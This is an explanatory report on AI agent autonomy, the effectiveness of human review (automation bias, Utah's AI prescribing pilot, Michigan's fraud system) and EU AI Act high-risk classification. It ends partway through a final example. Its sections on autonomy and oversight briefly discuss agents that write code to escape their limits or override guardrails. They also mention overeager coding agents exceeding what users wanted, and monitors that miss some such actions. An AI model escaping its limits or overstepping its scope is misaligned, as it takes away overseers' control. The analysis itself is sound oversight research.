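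The office could also keep both the identity check and the approvers, so the example supports adding a safe stop more than it supports removing people. The remaining argument for removing the approvers is that officials who catch very few errors could spend their time on appeals instead. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts the right level of autonomy at the point where expected harm and the cost of review balance. Human involvement can also make results worse. Feng and his co-authors mention cases where the information is so complex that users would introduce errors the agent would have avoided.

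A safe stop works best for failures that the system can detect, such as a broken sensor or a missing identity number. If the payroll record belongs to the right woman but lists wages from before her claim began, the agent detects no problem and does not stop, though an attentive official might notice the dates.

Some tasks also have no obvious safe state, whereas a car can usually pull over. When the benefits agent stops, payments have to continue, because freezing all pending payments at every failure would cause the harm the office wants to avoid. A wire transfer has to be stopped before the money leaves. Hsu and colleagues are right to insist on testing, and a regulator should accept a safe stop in place of human approval only if the tests include plausible mistakes as well as breakdowns.

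### The case against fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue against building such agents at all, rather than placing them in a higher risk tier. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and execute its own code "beyond predefined constraints". They reviewed agent products, industry surveys, news reports and earlier research, and considered how more autonomy would affect 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They found that both benefits and risks could grow for some values, such as efficiency, but concluded that more autonomy meant more risk for privacy, safety and security. They found no clear benefit in the final step to full autonomy.

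Their main reason is that people have less control over an agent that can create new code. At the lower levels, developers decide what code an agent can use and can block it from, for example, communicating with third parties. An agent that creates new code could open security holes that no developer foresaw or get around the limits that people set. Mitchell and colleagues also point to a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error.

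The review identifies plausible dangers but does not measure how often they occur or how much risk each step in autonomy adds. The false alarm supports a narrower conclusion than the paper draws. People caught the error because they had a second source of evidence, which an official who sees only the agent's summary does not have.

The definition also combines autonomy with reach. An agent that can write any code can give itself new ways to affect the world, so its reach has no fixed limit. The calculator agent runs without supervision but is far from fully autonomous by this definition. The paper's table of levels puts any agent that creates and executes new code at the top, which could include a coding agent that consults its user throughout. The argument therefore applies mostly to agents that can escape their limits, and it gives much less reason to worry about agents in general that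 work without an approver.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) gives the strongest reply, which starts from that distinction. It accepts that the concerns are genuine but defends agents that stay within a delegated scope, prove their identity with authenticated credentials and owe duties to the people they act for. If software outside the agent's control limits what the agent's code can access, people can let the agent work alone and still control what it may do. Feng and his co-authors similarly think that the highest level of autonomy may be justified in a closed environment, where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world.

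This reply is persuasive as long as the limits hold. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that they always will, since an agent might find a process that overrides a guardrail, and this doubt becomes more serious as agents become more capable. They are right about agents that can rewrite or escape their own limits, but their argument does not apply to the legislation agent, which can change only a dashboard.

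### What a level can tell a regulator

A regulator can use a system's level of autonomy to work out who is supposed to catch its errors, and therefore what evidence to ask for. If an official approves each suspension, the regulator should ask whether she really checks them. If nobody approves them, the regulator should ask for tests of the software limits and the safe stop.

However, an agent's official design may not match how it is used. Hsu and colleagues would look at how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. If reviewers approve by reflex, the agent moves up a tier regardless of its settings. A regulator of AI agents needs both this approach and the SAE approach, which classifies by design and is more practical before a product goes on sale, when there are no logs to examine.

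A product's level of autonomy can also change after it is sold. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the longest uninterrupted runs of its coding agent, Claude Code, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Experienced users approved actions automatically more often, but they also interrupted the agent more often. While using the same product, they were moving from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (on the loop).

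This makes it harder to use levels to assign blame. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the think tank Interface, proposes that responsibility for AI agents should shift from users to developers as autonomy rises. It draws on British law, under which the person in charge of a self-driving car is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. Shifting responsibility to developers is fair if the developer removed the user's control, but if the benefits office switched off the approval step to save time, the office should answer for the result.

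Autonomy is hard to measure. Feng and colleagues suggest first testing an agent without help, then adding human involvement until it succeeds often enough. But this measures how much help the agent needs, which is closer to capability than to the design choice they set out to measure. Their proposal for certificates is more useful. An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular set of tools in a particular environment, and the developer would have to renew the certificate if the tools or environment changed.

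Such a certificate would still not show how much harm an error could do. A single level for the whole agent is also too coarse, since the office might reasonably let its agent fetch payroll records on its own but require approval for suspensions. A regulator should therefore ask for the level of autonomy for each kind of action, what that action can change, and how easily the office can undo it.

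## When human involvement counts as supervision, and whether it works

An official who must approve every suspension at the benefits office is in the loop, but she supervises the agent only if she can notice a mistake and stop it. She needs the information and time to check the agent's work, and the competence to see that a quarterly wage total does not show which weeks a claimant worked. She also needs the authority to refuse, which she hardly has if her manager treats every refusal as a delay. If any of these is missing, her approval gives the claimant little protection.

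For a review to count as what privacy lawyers call meaningful human involvement, the reviewer must be able to understand the machine's result, assess it and change it.

### How laws word the conditions

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation cannot escape it just by having somebody sign each decision, according to the 2018 *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* from the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of European privacy regulators. The guidelines require human oversight to be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If an official routinely applies the machine's result without influencing it, the decision is still solely automated.

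The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts this standard into statute. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not list what makes involvement meaningful. Organisations must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can specify by regulation what counts. This leaves room for new kinds of system, but a manager can't tell from the Act whether a two-minute check is enough.

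California's privacy regulator has written a more concrete test. From January 2027, businesses must follow its regulations on automated decision-making technology, which cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and credit. A human counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. A landlord's employee who sees only "reject" next to an applicant's name would fail this test even if she had the authority to overrule the software.

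Under all three regimes, real human involvement takes a decision outside the rules on automated decisions, so organisations have a reason to overstate it. Article 14 of the AI Act avoids this problem by making oversight a duty for high-risk systems instead of an exemption. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must design the system so that overseers can understand its abilities and limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

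Article 14 is mostly about what overseers are able to do, so a provider could satisfy much of it with a stop button that nobody ever presses. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats effective oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address. An inspector can quickly confirm that the button exists, but would need to run an experiment to learn whether overseers would press it at the right moment.

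None of these rules sets a minimum time per case, which is a serious gap. Even a competent official who has to review 300 files in a seven-hour day has 84 seconds for each.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven consider control of the whole system rather than a single review. They write mainly about weapons and self-driving cars, and point out that a person can be in the loop and still be unable to influence what matters. They propose two conditions for meaningful human control, adapted from a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their actions.

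The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. Suppose the benefits office wants to stop payments only to people who concealed wages. If its agent also suspends claimants who share a name with someone who has a job, the agent does not track the office's reasons. Having an official approve every suspension fixes this only if she catches those cases.

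The tracing condition requires that, for any outcome, at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. An official who clicks "approve" without knowing how the agent matches names does not qualify, but a manager who tested the matching and accepted its error rate might.

These conditions explain how people can control a system that acts without asking them. Software that blocks a suspension when the identity numbers differ makes the agent track the office's reasons better than a tired approver does. But the conditions don't settle whose reasons should count, and a finance department that wants overpayments back quickly may disagree with officials who want proof first. Tracing is also a weak safeguard by itself, because a manager can be fully responsible for a wrong suspension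 that nobody could have stopped. A regulator therefore also needs to ask about the individual review.

### Utah's move from approval to sampling

Supervision can also loosen over time. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first-time prescriptions for acne. The table is based on the company's description, as reported in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

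| Stage | Patients | Physicians' role | First chance to catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription | Before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case, at least weekly | Up to a week afterwards |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every escalation or side effect | Up to a month afterwards, if at all |

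ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages differently, with one physician in the first, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. In both versions, no physician sees a prescription before it takes effect from the second stage onwards, so the system is acting without supervision. Later review can still protect the next patient and shorten the harm to the current one.

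This is defensible for acne creams. The system serves only adults, does not treat severe acne or prescribe oral medicines, and can choose only from pre-approved treatments. A patient whose skin reacts badly can stop using the cream and message a physician. These limits probably do more for safety than the third-stage reviews. If the system issued ten bad prescriptions in a month, reviewing a 10% sample would miss all of them about 35% of the time.

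The tests for moving to the next stage are weaker than they look. Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. But the company reports that clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations before the pilot. The physicians also judge prescriptions the system has already written, so some of their agreement may be deference.

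A record of no serious adverse events among 100 patients is weak evidence too. If each patient had a 3% chance of such an event, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none. With 500 patients, the same would be true if each had about a 0.6% chance. In the first stage, any good record also reflects the work of both the AI and the physicians, so it cannot show how patients would do without the physicians.

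Utah set higher thresholds for a pilot in which the company Legion renews psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician reviews the first 250 requests in advance and must agree with the system on more than 98% of them. The next 1,000 are reviewed afterwards, with a threshold of 99%. The system must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects signs of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. The higher thresholds are reasonable because missing a suicide risk is far more harmful than prescribing the wrong acne cream.

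The pilot does better on tracing. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla responsible for monitoring the system and forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of service. The state also says it does not endorse the technology.

Utah's doctors objected to an earlier pilot that let Doctronic's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines. Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) called the state's method "a flawed regulatory playbook". Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, notes that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asks whether Nolla's system is a medical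 device that needs FDA review.

### Fraud findings with and without staff in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency offers a rare comparison of decisions made with and without staff. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for benefit fraud. In many cases, MiDAS found fraud and set the penalty by itself. In others, it started the case and an investigator took over. The penalties could reach 400%, according to the Associated Press (2017).

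Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that an early review of some of these cases found the computer wrong 93% of the time, a figure that became famous. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results. The agency reviewed 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator.

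Investigators may have cut the error rate in half, but the agency did not assign cases to them at random, and the cases they received may have had stronger evidence from the start. In most reversals, the claimant had received money she was not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud, so the original finding was partly correct. The program could compare wages with claims, but that comparison provides little evidence of intent.

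The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report on the cases with staff involvement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), helps explain the alarming 44% figure. In that report, 72% of reversals came from a single practice. Employers reported wages by quarter, and the agency averaged them over the whole quarter. For example, a woman might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose her job and then claim benefits. Averaging would show her earning $500 every week, including the eight weeks in which she had no work, so her claim would look fraudulent.

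The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Without those reversals, the agency would have overturned about 13% of the cases in the interim report instead of 47.5%. Investigators could hardly have acted as a check on the averaging, because it was their own agency's method. A reviewer who applies the same wrong rule as the machine will make the same mistake, no matter how much time she has.

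Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. Calling the claimant may therefore help a benefits official more than rereading the file.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015. *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes a court settlement that made the agency's reforms binding. A new state law now requires human verification before any finding of fraud.

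### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and compared their assumptions with research on how people use automated advice. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. They fail to spot an algorithm's errors, and when they overrule it, they often make the result worse.

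Green also concludes that oversight requirements can do harm by making a faulty algorithm look acceptable. An agency can buy a poor system, put an official at the end of the process and blame that official when something goes wrong. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review the case before the agency could go ahead.

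The evidence is stronger for the first conclusion than for the second, which is about how agencies and the public would have behaved without the oversight rules. Green's argument also doesn't justify removing reviewers from systems already in use, because a reviewer who catches a third of the errors still spares some people a wrong decision. But his proposal is right to put the burden of proof on the agency, which can test its reviewers when a claimant cannot.

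### What reviewers do in experiments

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people a simulated flight task, with or without a computer aid that was usually right. People with the aid missed events it did not point out. They also followed its wrong recommendations when other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. A benefits official would make the first kind of error by overlooking an urgent claim that the agent had not flagged, and the second by approving a suspension that the payroll record did not support.

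Professional experience reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers planted wrong suggestions in 12 of the last 40 cases, far more than a good product would produce, so the experiment shows how radiologists respond to errors but not how many errors would reach patients.

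People can also reject good advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the largest of these experiments. It recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose between two applicants for a job or loan 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals earned more if they chose those who had done well.

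One group decided alone. A second got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third got advice from a "generic" AI that used both, and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They also showed how each characteristic had affected the grade.

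Participants followed the two AIs equally often. Without AI, they had favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference but not bias by nationality. The generic AI led participants to favour men instead and to discriminate against Italians. So the warning and explanations, which resemble what Article 14 requires providers to supply, did not stop a biased system from influencing decisions.

But participants often ignored the AI's advice, a tendency Gaudeul and colleagues call algorithm aversion. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. They often overrode the AI in favour of applicants they already preferred. An office's staff could therefore override an AI often and still supervise it poorly.

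The stakes were only a few euros, and nobody had to explain a decision to a rejected applicant. Professionals might be more careful at work but also less independent, since those interviewed afterwards said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

Results from a real recruitment platform are more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared recruiters who searched for candidates themselves, automatic matching, and a combination of the two. Recruiters produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's alone, and more deliberation was associated with fairer results. If recruiters chose how long to deliberate, the more careful ones may have been fairer anyway. Still, the finding supports giving reviewers more time, which is the condition the laws leave out.

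Practice with a system does not seem to be enough to make human supervision effective. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers describe an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked. The same article mentions child welfare experts who did correct an algorithm's wrong advice, which may have been because they had information about the families that the algorithm lacked.

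### How often people check AI agents

These experiments involve one recommendation at a time, but an agent can ask for approval dozens of times in an hour. Anthropic has published data on how users respond to these requests in Claude Code, which by default asks before each action. New users switched to approving everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%.

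Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have not given up supervising, and argues that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The reasons for the interruptions only partly support this view, because many users were managing their own work rather than catching something dangerous. In 32% of cases users interrupted to supply missing context or a correction, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they already had the help they needed.

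Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. This is an upper limit, because the AI that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67%), where a mistake would probably be hardest to notice, than in the simplest ones (87%).

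Only 0.8% of the actions in the sample appeared irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Nearly half of all the actions were in software engineering, where people can test the work and often restore an earlier version. A benefits office that uses its agent mainly for payments would have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

These figures measure how much people intervene. They don't include how many harmful actions users stopped or missed, so they are not enough to calculate how well the supervision works.

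### Ten harmful actions in a thousand

Suppose the benefits agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. A reviewer spends ten seconds on each action and stops four of the harmful ones. For simplicity, assume she never blocks a harmless one.

Her work takes about two hours and 47 minutes. Six harmful actions still go through each day, or 1,500 in a year of 250 working days. Of the actions she approves, 0.6% are harmful, compared with 1% of unchecked actions. If all harmful actions are equally serious, her review cuts expected harm by 40%, which is useful but far from enough to make the agent safe.

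The office could easily miss this, because the reviewer makes the right decision on 994 of the 1,000 actions, an accuracy of 99.4%. A colleague who approved everything without reading it would score 99%. To tell them apart, the office has to know what share of the *harmful* actions each of them stops. The reviewer stops 40% and the colleague stops none.

The reviewer needs about 42 minutes of work for each harmful action she stops. That is a good use of her time if the action would have left a family without rent money, but a poor one if it would have put a note in the wrong folder.

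In the same total time, the reviewer could spend 100 seconds on each of the 100 riskiest actions, as picked out by software. Let *s* be the share of harmful actions that the software includes, and *d* the share of those that she then catches. She stops 10 × *s* × *d* harmful actions, which is an improvement if *s* × *d* is more than 0.4. If the software includes eight of the ten harmful actions, she has to catch more than half of those eight. That seems achievable with ten times as long for each action, provided that she can see the original records. But she would have no chance to stop the two harmful actions that the software left out.

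### Design changes that improve detection

Reviewers miss errors partly because errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading files is a different task from searching pictures, but a reviewer who has approved 99 sound actions in a row will probably expect the next one to be sound too.

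Airport security deals with this by inserting false images of weapons into baggage scans. A benefits office could do the same with invented cases that contain known errors, as long as they cannot reach the payment system. The test cases make errors less rare and keep reviewers alert. They also let the office measure how often reviewers catch errors, which it cannot do from ordinary approval logs. But the office can only plant errors that somebody has thought of. Michigan's agency would have been unlikely to plant a case to test its wage averaging, because it believed the averaging was correct.

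Reviewers also do better if they think before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people decide for themselves first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did, but people liked them less. An office with a backlog may be tempted to remove them, so it makes sense to keep them for decisions like suspensions, where extra time to think matters most.

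Feedback and clear instructions should also help. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's interviews did not know whether their decisions had turned out well and wanted guidance on when to overrule the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends both, along with continuous monitoring of outcomes, but the experiment did not test these proposals.

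Reviewers also need a reason to do the work properly. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, cites a report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs because they had used AI to grade them. If an office pays reviewers by the file, or gives them far more files than they can read, some of them may have AI do their reviews.

Software can take over part of the checking openly. Claude Code has an automatic mode that screens the agent's actions and blocks those that go beyond what the user wanted. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that the mode missed 17% of such actions in Anthropic's tests and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. At those rates, it would stop about eight of the ten harmful actions in the example, twice as many as the reviewer, and block four harmless ones. The comparison is rough because the tests covered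 overeager coding agents, not mistakes about wages. Anthropic does not recommend the mode as a replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high.

Using both the software and the reviewer would be better than using either alone, although the gain may be smaller than it seems. After the software has removed eight harmful actions, the reviewer has to find the two it classified as normal among nearly a thousand. If she still caught 40%, she would stop about one a day. She would be more useful reviewing only the suspensions, with the payroll records open and time to call the claimant.

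## How EU law classifies a system as high-risk

The benefits agent is in the AI Act's high-risk tier whether its reviewer stops four in ten harmful actions or all of them. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* page lists the classification steps in order. The provider first confirms that its software is an AI system and identifies its intended purpose. It then checks two routes into the tier, one for regulated products and one for a list of sensitive uses. If a listed use applies, the provider can look for an exemption. Finally, it checks whether the transitional rules for older systems apply.

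Providers who want more detail have only draft guidelines to work from. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, the law required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, but it did not release a draft until 19 May. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. As of early December, it does not appear to have done so. The final guidelines will not bind the courts, since only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

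### The product-safety route

The first route covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Annex I of the Act lists these laws, which apply to toys, lifts, medical devices, gas appliances, cars, aircraft and other products. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is one of these products or a safety component of one, and if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks that the product meets the legal requirements.

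AI is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, as with software that shuts down equipment when gas builds up. It is also a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property, whatever the manufacturer meant it for. In one example from the European Commission, AI makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the AI is still a safety component if a malfunction could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. AI that only fits the heating schedule to a family's habits is not a safety component, because the worst result of a failure is a cold house or a higher bill.

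Under the draft, purely financial loss and damage to someone's reputation do not count as danger, which keeps most office agents out of the product route. An agent that sends a company's savings to the wrong account does serious harm, but it does not endanger health or safety in the sense the Commission uses.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act on 8 July 2026, narrowed this route slightly. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar aims unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The gas appliance still qualifies, but a product that needs outside assessment only because of radio interference, for example, no longer meets the second condition.

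The amendment changed more for machinery. Software that stops a factory robot when someone enters its work area can still be high-risk, but the AI Act's requirements will no longer apply to it directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The draft guidelines predate this change, so manufacturers should follow the amendment where the two differ.

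A manufacturer cannot avoid the high-risk tier by choosing an easier assessment. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow official technical standards. Under the draft, a toy whose AI is a safety component remains high-risk even if its manufacturer uses that option, because the law still subjects such toys to stricter scrutiny than ordinary toys.

### The listed-use route

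The second route, in Article 6(2), covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas. A system is high-risk under this route only if its intended purpose includes one of the listed uses; operating in one of the areas is not enough. The European Commission treats the list as exhaustive.

The table pairs one listed use from each area with a similar use that the list does not cover. The listed uses come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, a copy of the legal text. Most of the uses in the last column come from the Annex or the draft guidelines, but those for infrastructure, education and employment are inferences from the wording.

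| Area | A listed use | A use outside the list |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Recognising people's emotions | Confirming that someone is who she claims to be |
| Critical infrastructure | Keeping the water supply safe | Sending out water bills |
| Education | Detecting cheating in exams | Drawing up a class timetable |
| Employment | Filtering job applications | Comparing bids from supplier companies |
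| Essential services | Rating a person's credit | Rating a company's credit from its accounts |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating evidence for the police | An accounting firm's own checks for money laundering |
| Migration | Helping officials examine asylum claims | Verifying travel documents |
| Justice and elections | Helping a judge apply the law to a case | Organising a political campaign's logistics |

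The accounting firm is outside the list because it runs the checks to meet its own legal obligations. If the police had delegated the checks to the firm, it would be acting on their behalf, and the list's law enforcement uses could apply. Likewise, a city could not take its benefits agent out of the high-risk tier by paying a private contractor to run it.

A provider whose system has a listed use may claim one of the exemptions for minor tasks only if the system does not profile people. The product route has no such exemptions. High-risk status doesn't make a use lawful, since other laws, such as the GDPR, may restrict or forbid it.

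### Why the intended purpose decides

The same software can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. A program that sorts documents by topic could organise recipes or decide which asylum claims officials read first. A law that classified the program itself would be too strict for the recipes or too lenient for the asylum claims. Classifying by purpose avoids this problem, and the provider knows the purpose before the first sale.

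This approach is weak because the provider writes the description that determines its own duties. It could sell a recruitment tool as a "document assistant" and let customers discover its other uses. Paragraph 12 of the draft is meant to prevent this. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission treats those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially if they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show a manager comparing candidates.

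This is a fair way to treat general-purpose systems, because the provider controls its sales materials and can easily state clear limits, but it stretches the wording of the Act. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies, and the Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside it. A provider could argue in court that vague advertising does not specify recruitment or any other high-risk use. If the Commission's reading prevails, a general office assistant could be high-risk even though most customers only want help with e-mail.

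Many providers will probably respond by excluding every listed use in all their materials. That may only pass the duties to the customer. Under Article 25, a business that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. The 2026 amendment requires the original provider to help by sharing documents and known limitations and providing access for testing, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one.

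A clear exclusion therefore keeps the provider's product out of the high-risk tier and releases the provider from the duty to help. A small employer that ignores the exclusion and uses the assistant to rank applicants could become responsible for the technical documentation of a system it did not build. The employer deserves some of the blame, but the rule gives it the heaviest duties even though it is the party least able to carry them out.

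### Why a human reviewer does not lower the tier

Having a person check a system's outputs does not change its risk tier under the AI Act because, according to paragraph 70 of the draft, the reviewer does not change what the system is for. Software that evaluates job applicants is still evaluating them if a recruiter signs off on its results. Readers of the Act often assume that human review lowers the tier, perhaps because real human involvement does make a difference under Article 22 of the GDPR.

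Exempting systems whose output a person reviews would be self-defeating. If an employer could take a hiring system out of the high-risk tier by appointing a recruiter to check its rankings, the oversight duty in Article 14 would no longer require the employer to keep the recruiter. The requirements on accuracy and risk management, which protect applicants when the recruiter misses a mistake, would no longer apply either.

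Under paragraph 71, when a provider claims an exemption for a minor task, human involvement counts only as evidence. For example, adding an "approve" button to software that ranks candidates would not make the ranking a minor task.

The provider must classify a recruitment system before it knows which employers will buy it, so the tier is the same whether an employer's recruiters read every application or accept every ranking. Reading every application helps an employer meet the oversight duties that come with the tier, but it cannot treat good supervision as a reason to use a poorly tested system.

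### Linked components count as one system

A provider could try to avoid the high-risk tier by dividing a system into parts. One program might convert CVs into text, another extract each applicant's years of experience, and a third rank the applicants. Only the third obviously evaluates anyone. Under paragraph 75 of the draft, the European Commission would judge all three as one system if together they materially influence a decision about a person. The text converter might qualify for an exemption on its own, but not as part of the recruitment system.

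A part of a system falls outside the high-risk classification if it is separable and does not influence the decision. An agent that books meeting rooms for interviews does not affect who gets an interview, so a provider could treat it separately.

The draft is less clear about tools that an agent can use. Paragraph 75 applies to agentic systems only if their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. Paragraph 90 seems to deny the exemptions to any part of an agentic system, and its cross-reference leads to a paragraph on a different subject. Read literally, paragraph 90 would remove the exemption from a tool that finds duplicate job applications as soon as an agent that books meeting rooms could use it. The Commission should adopt the narrower reading in the final version, because the broader one adds duties without protecting any applicant.

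Judging the parts together also creates practical work, because they often come from different companies. Under Article 25 as amended, the provider of a high-risk system needs written agreements with its suppliers about the information and technical help they will provide. Free and open-source components are exempt, apart from general-purpose AI models. These agreements are easier to arrange for a system with a fixed list of suppliers than for an agent that finds a new tool during a task and starts using it within seconds.

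### When the rules apply

The high-risk requirements were due to apply to listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to products from 2 August 2027. The 2026 amendment postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late technical standards, which show providers how to comply, and to national authorities that were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline. By October 2026, they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

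If a provider lawfully sells even one unit of a recruitment agent before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, so the benefits agent could operate without complying for more than two and a half years after the rules begin to apply to new systems.

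This spares companies from rebuilding products they sold lawfully, but it also rewards them for selling a system just before the deadline. Providers of agents frequently replace the underlying language model, so they could soon lose this advantage if authorities treat a new model as a significant change to the design.

### An agent that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company buys an agent that reads 300 applications for a vacancy, compares them with the job description and gives a recruiter a ranked list. The agent has access only to a folder of CVs, and it can't write to the candidates or change any record.

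The agent infers its ranking from the applications, so it is an AI system. It is not part of a regulated product, but it is high-risk because Annex III lists systems intended to "analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", which is what the agent does. No exemption applies, because ranking is more than a narrow procedural task and because predicting how well somebody would do a job is profiling. The recruiter's review does not change the classification, and neither would splitting the agent into separate programs.

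If the company used a general office assistant for the same work, the answer would depend on how the provider had presented it. If the provider had advertised it for all office work without clear limits, paragraph 12 would make the assistant high-risk. If the provider had consistently excluded recruitment, the company would probably have changed the intended purpose and taken on the provider's duties. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on such changes of responsibility. Applicants should get the same protection in both cases, though from different companies.

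### An agent that can delete a database or move money

The same company has a second agent, which maintains its computer systems and pays its suppliers. It can delete the customer database and transfer up to €1 million without anyone's approval. It does not evaluate people, and its provider sells it only for system maintenance and supplier payments.

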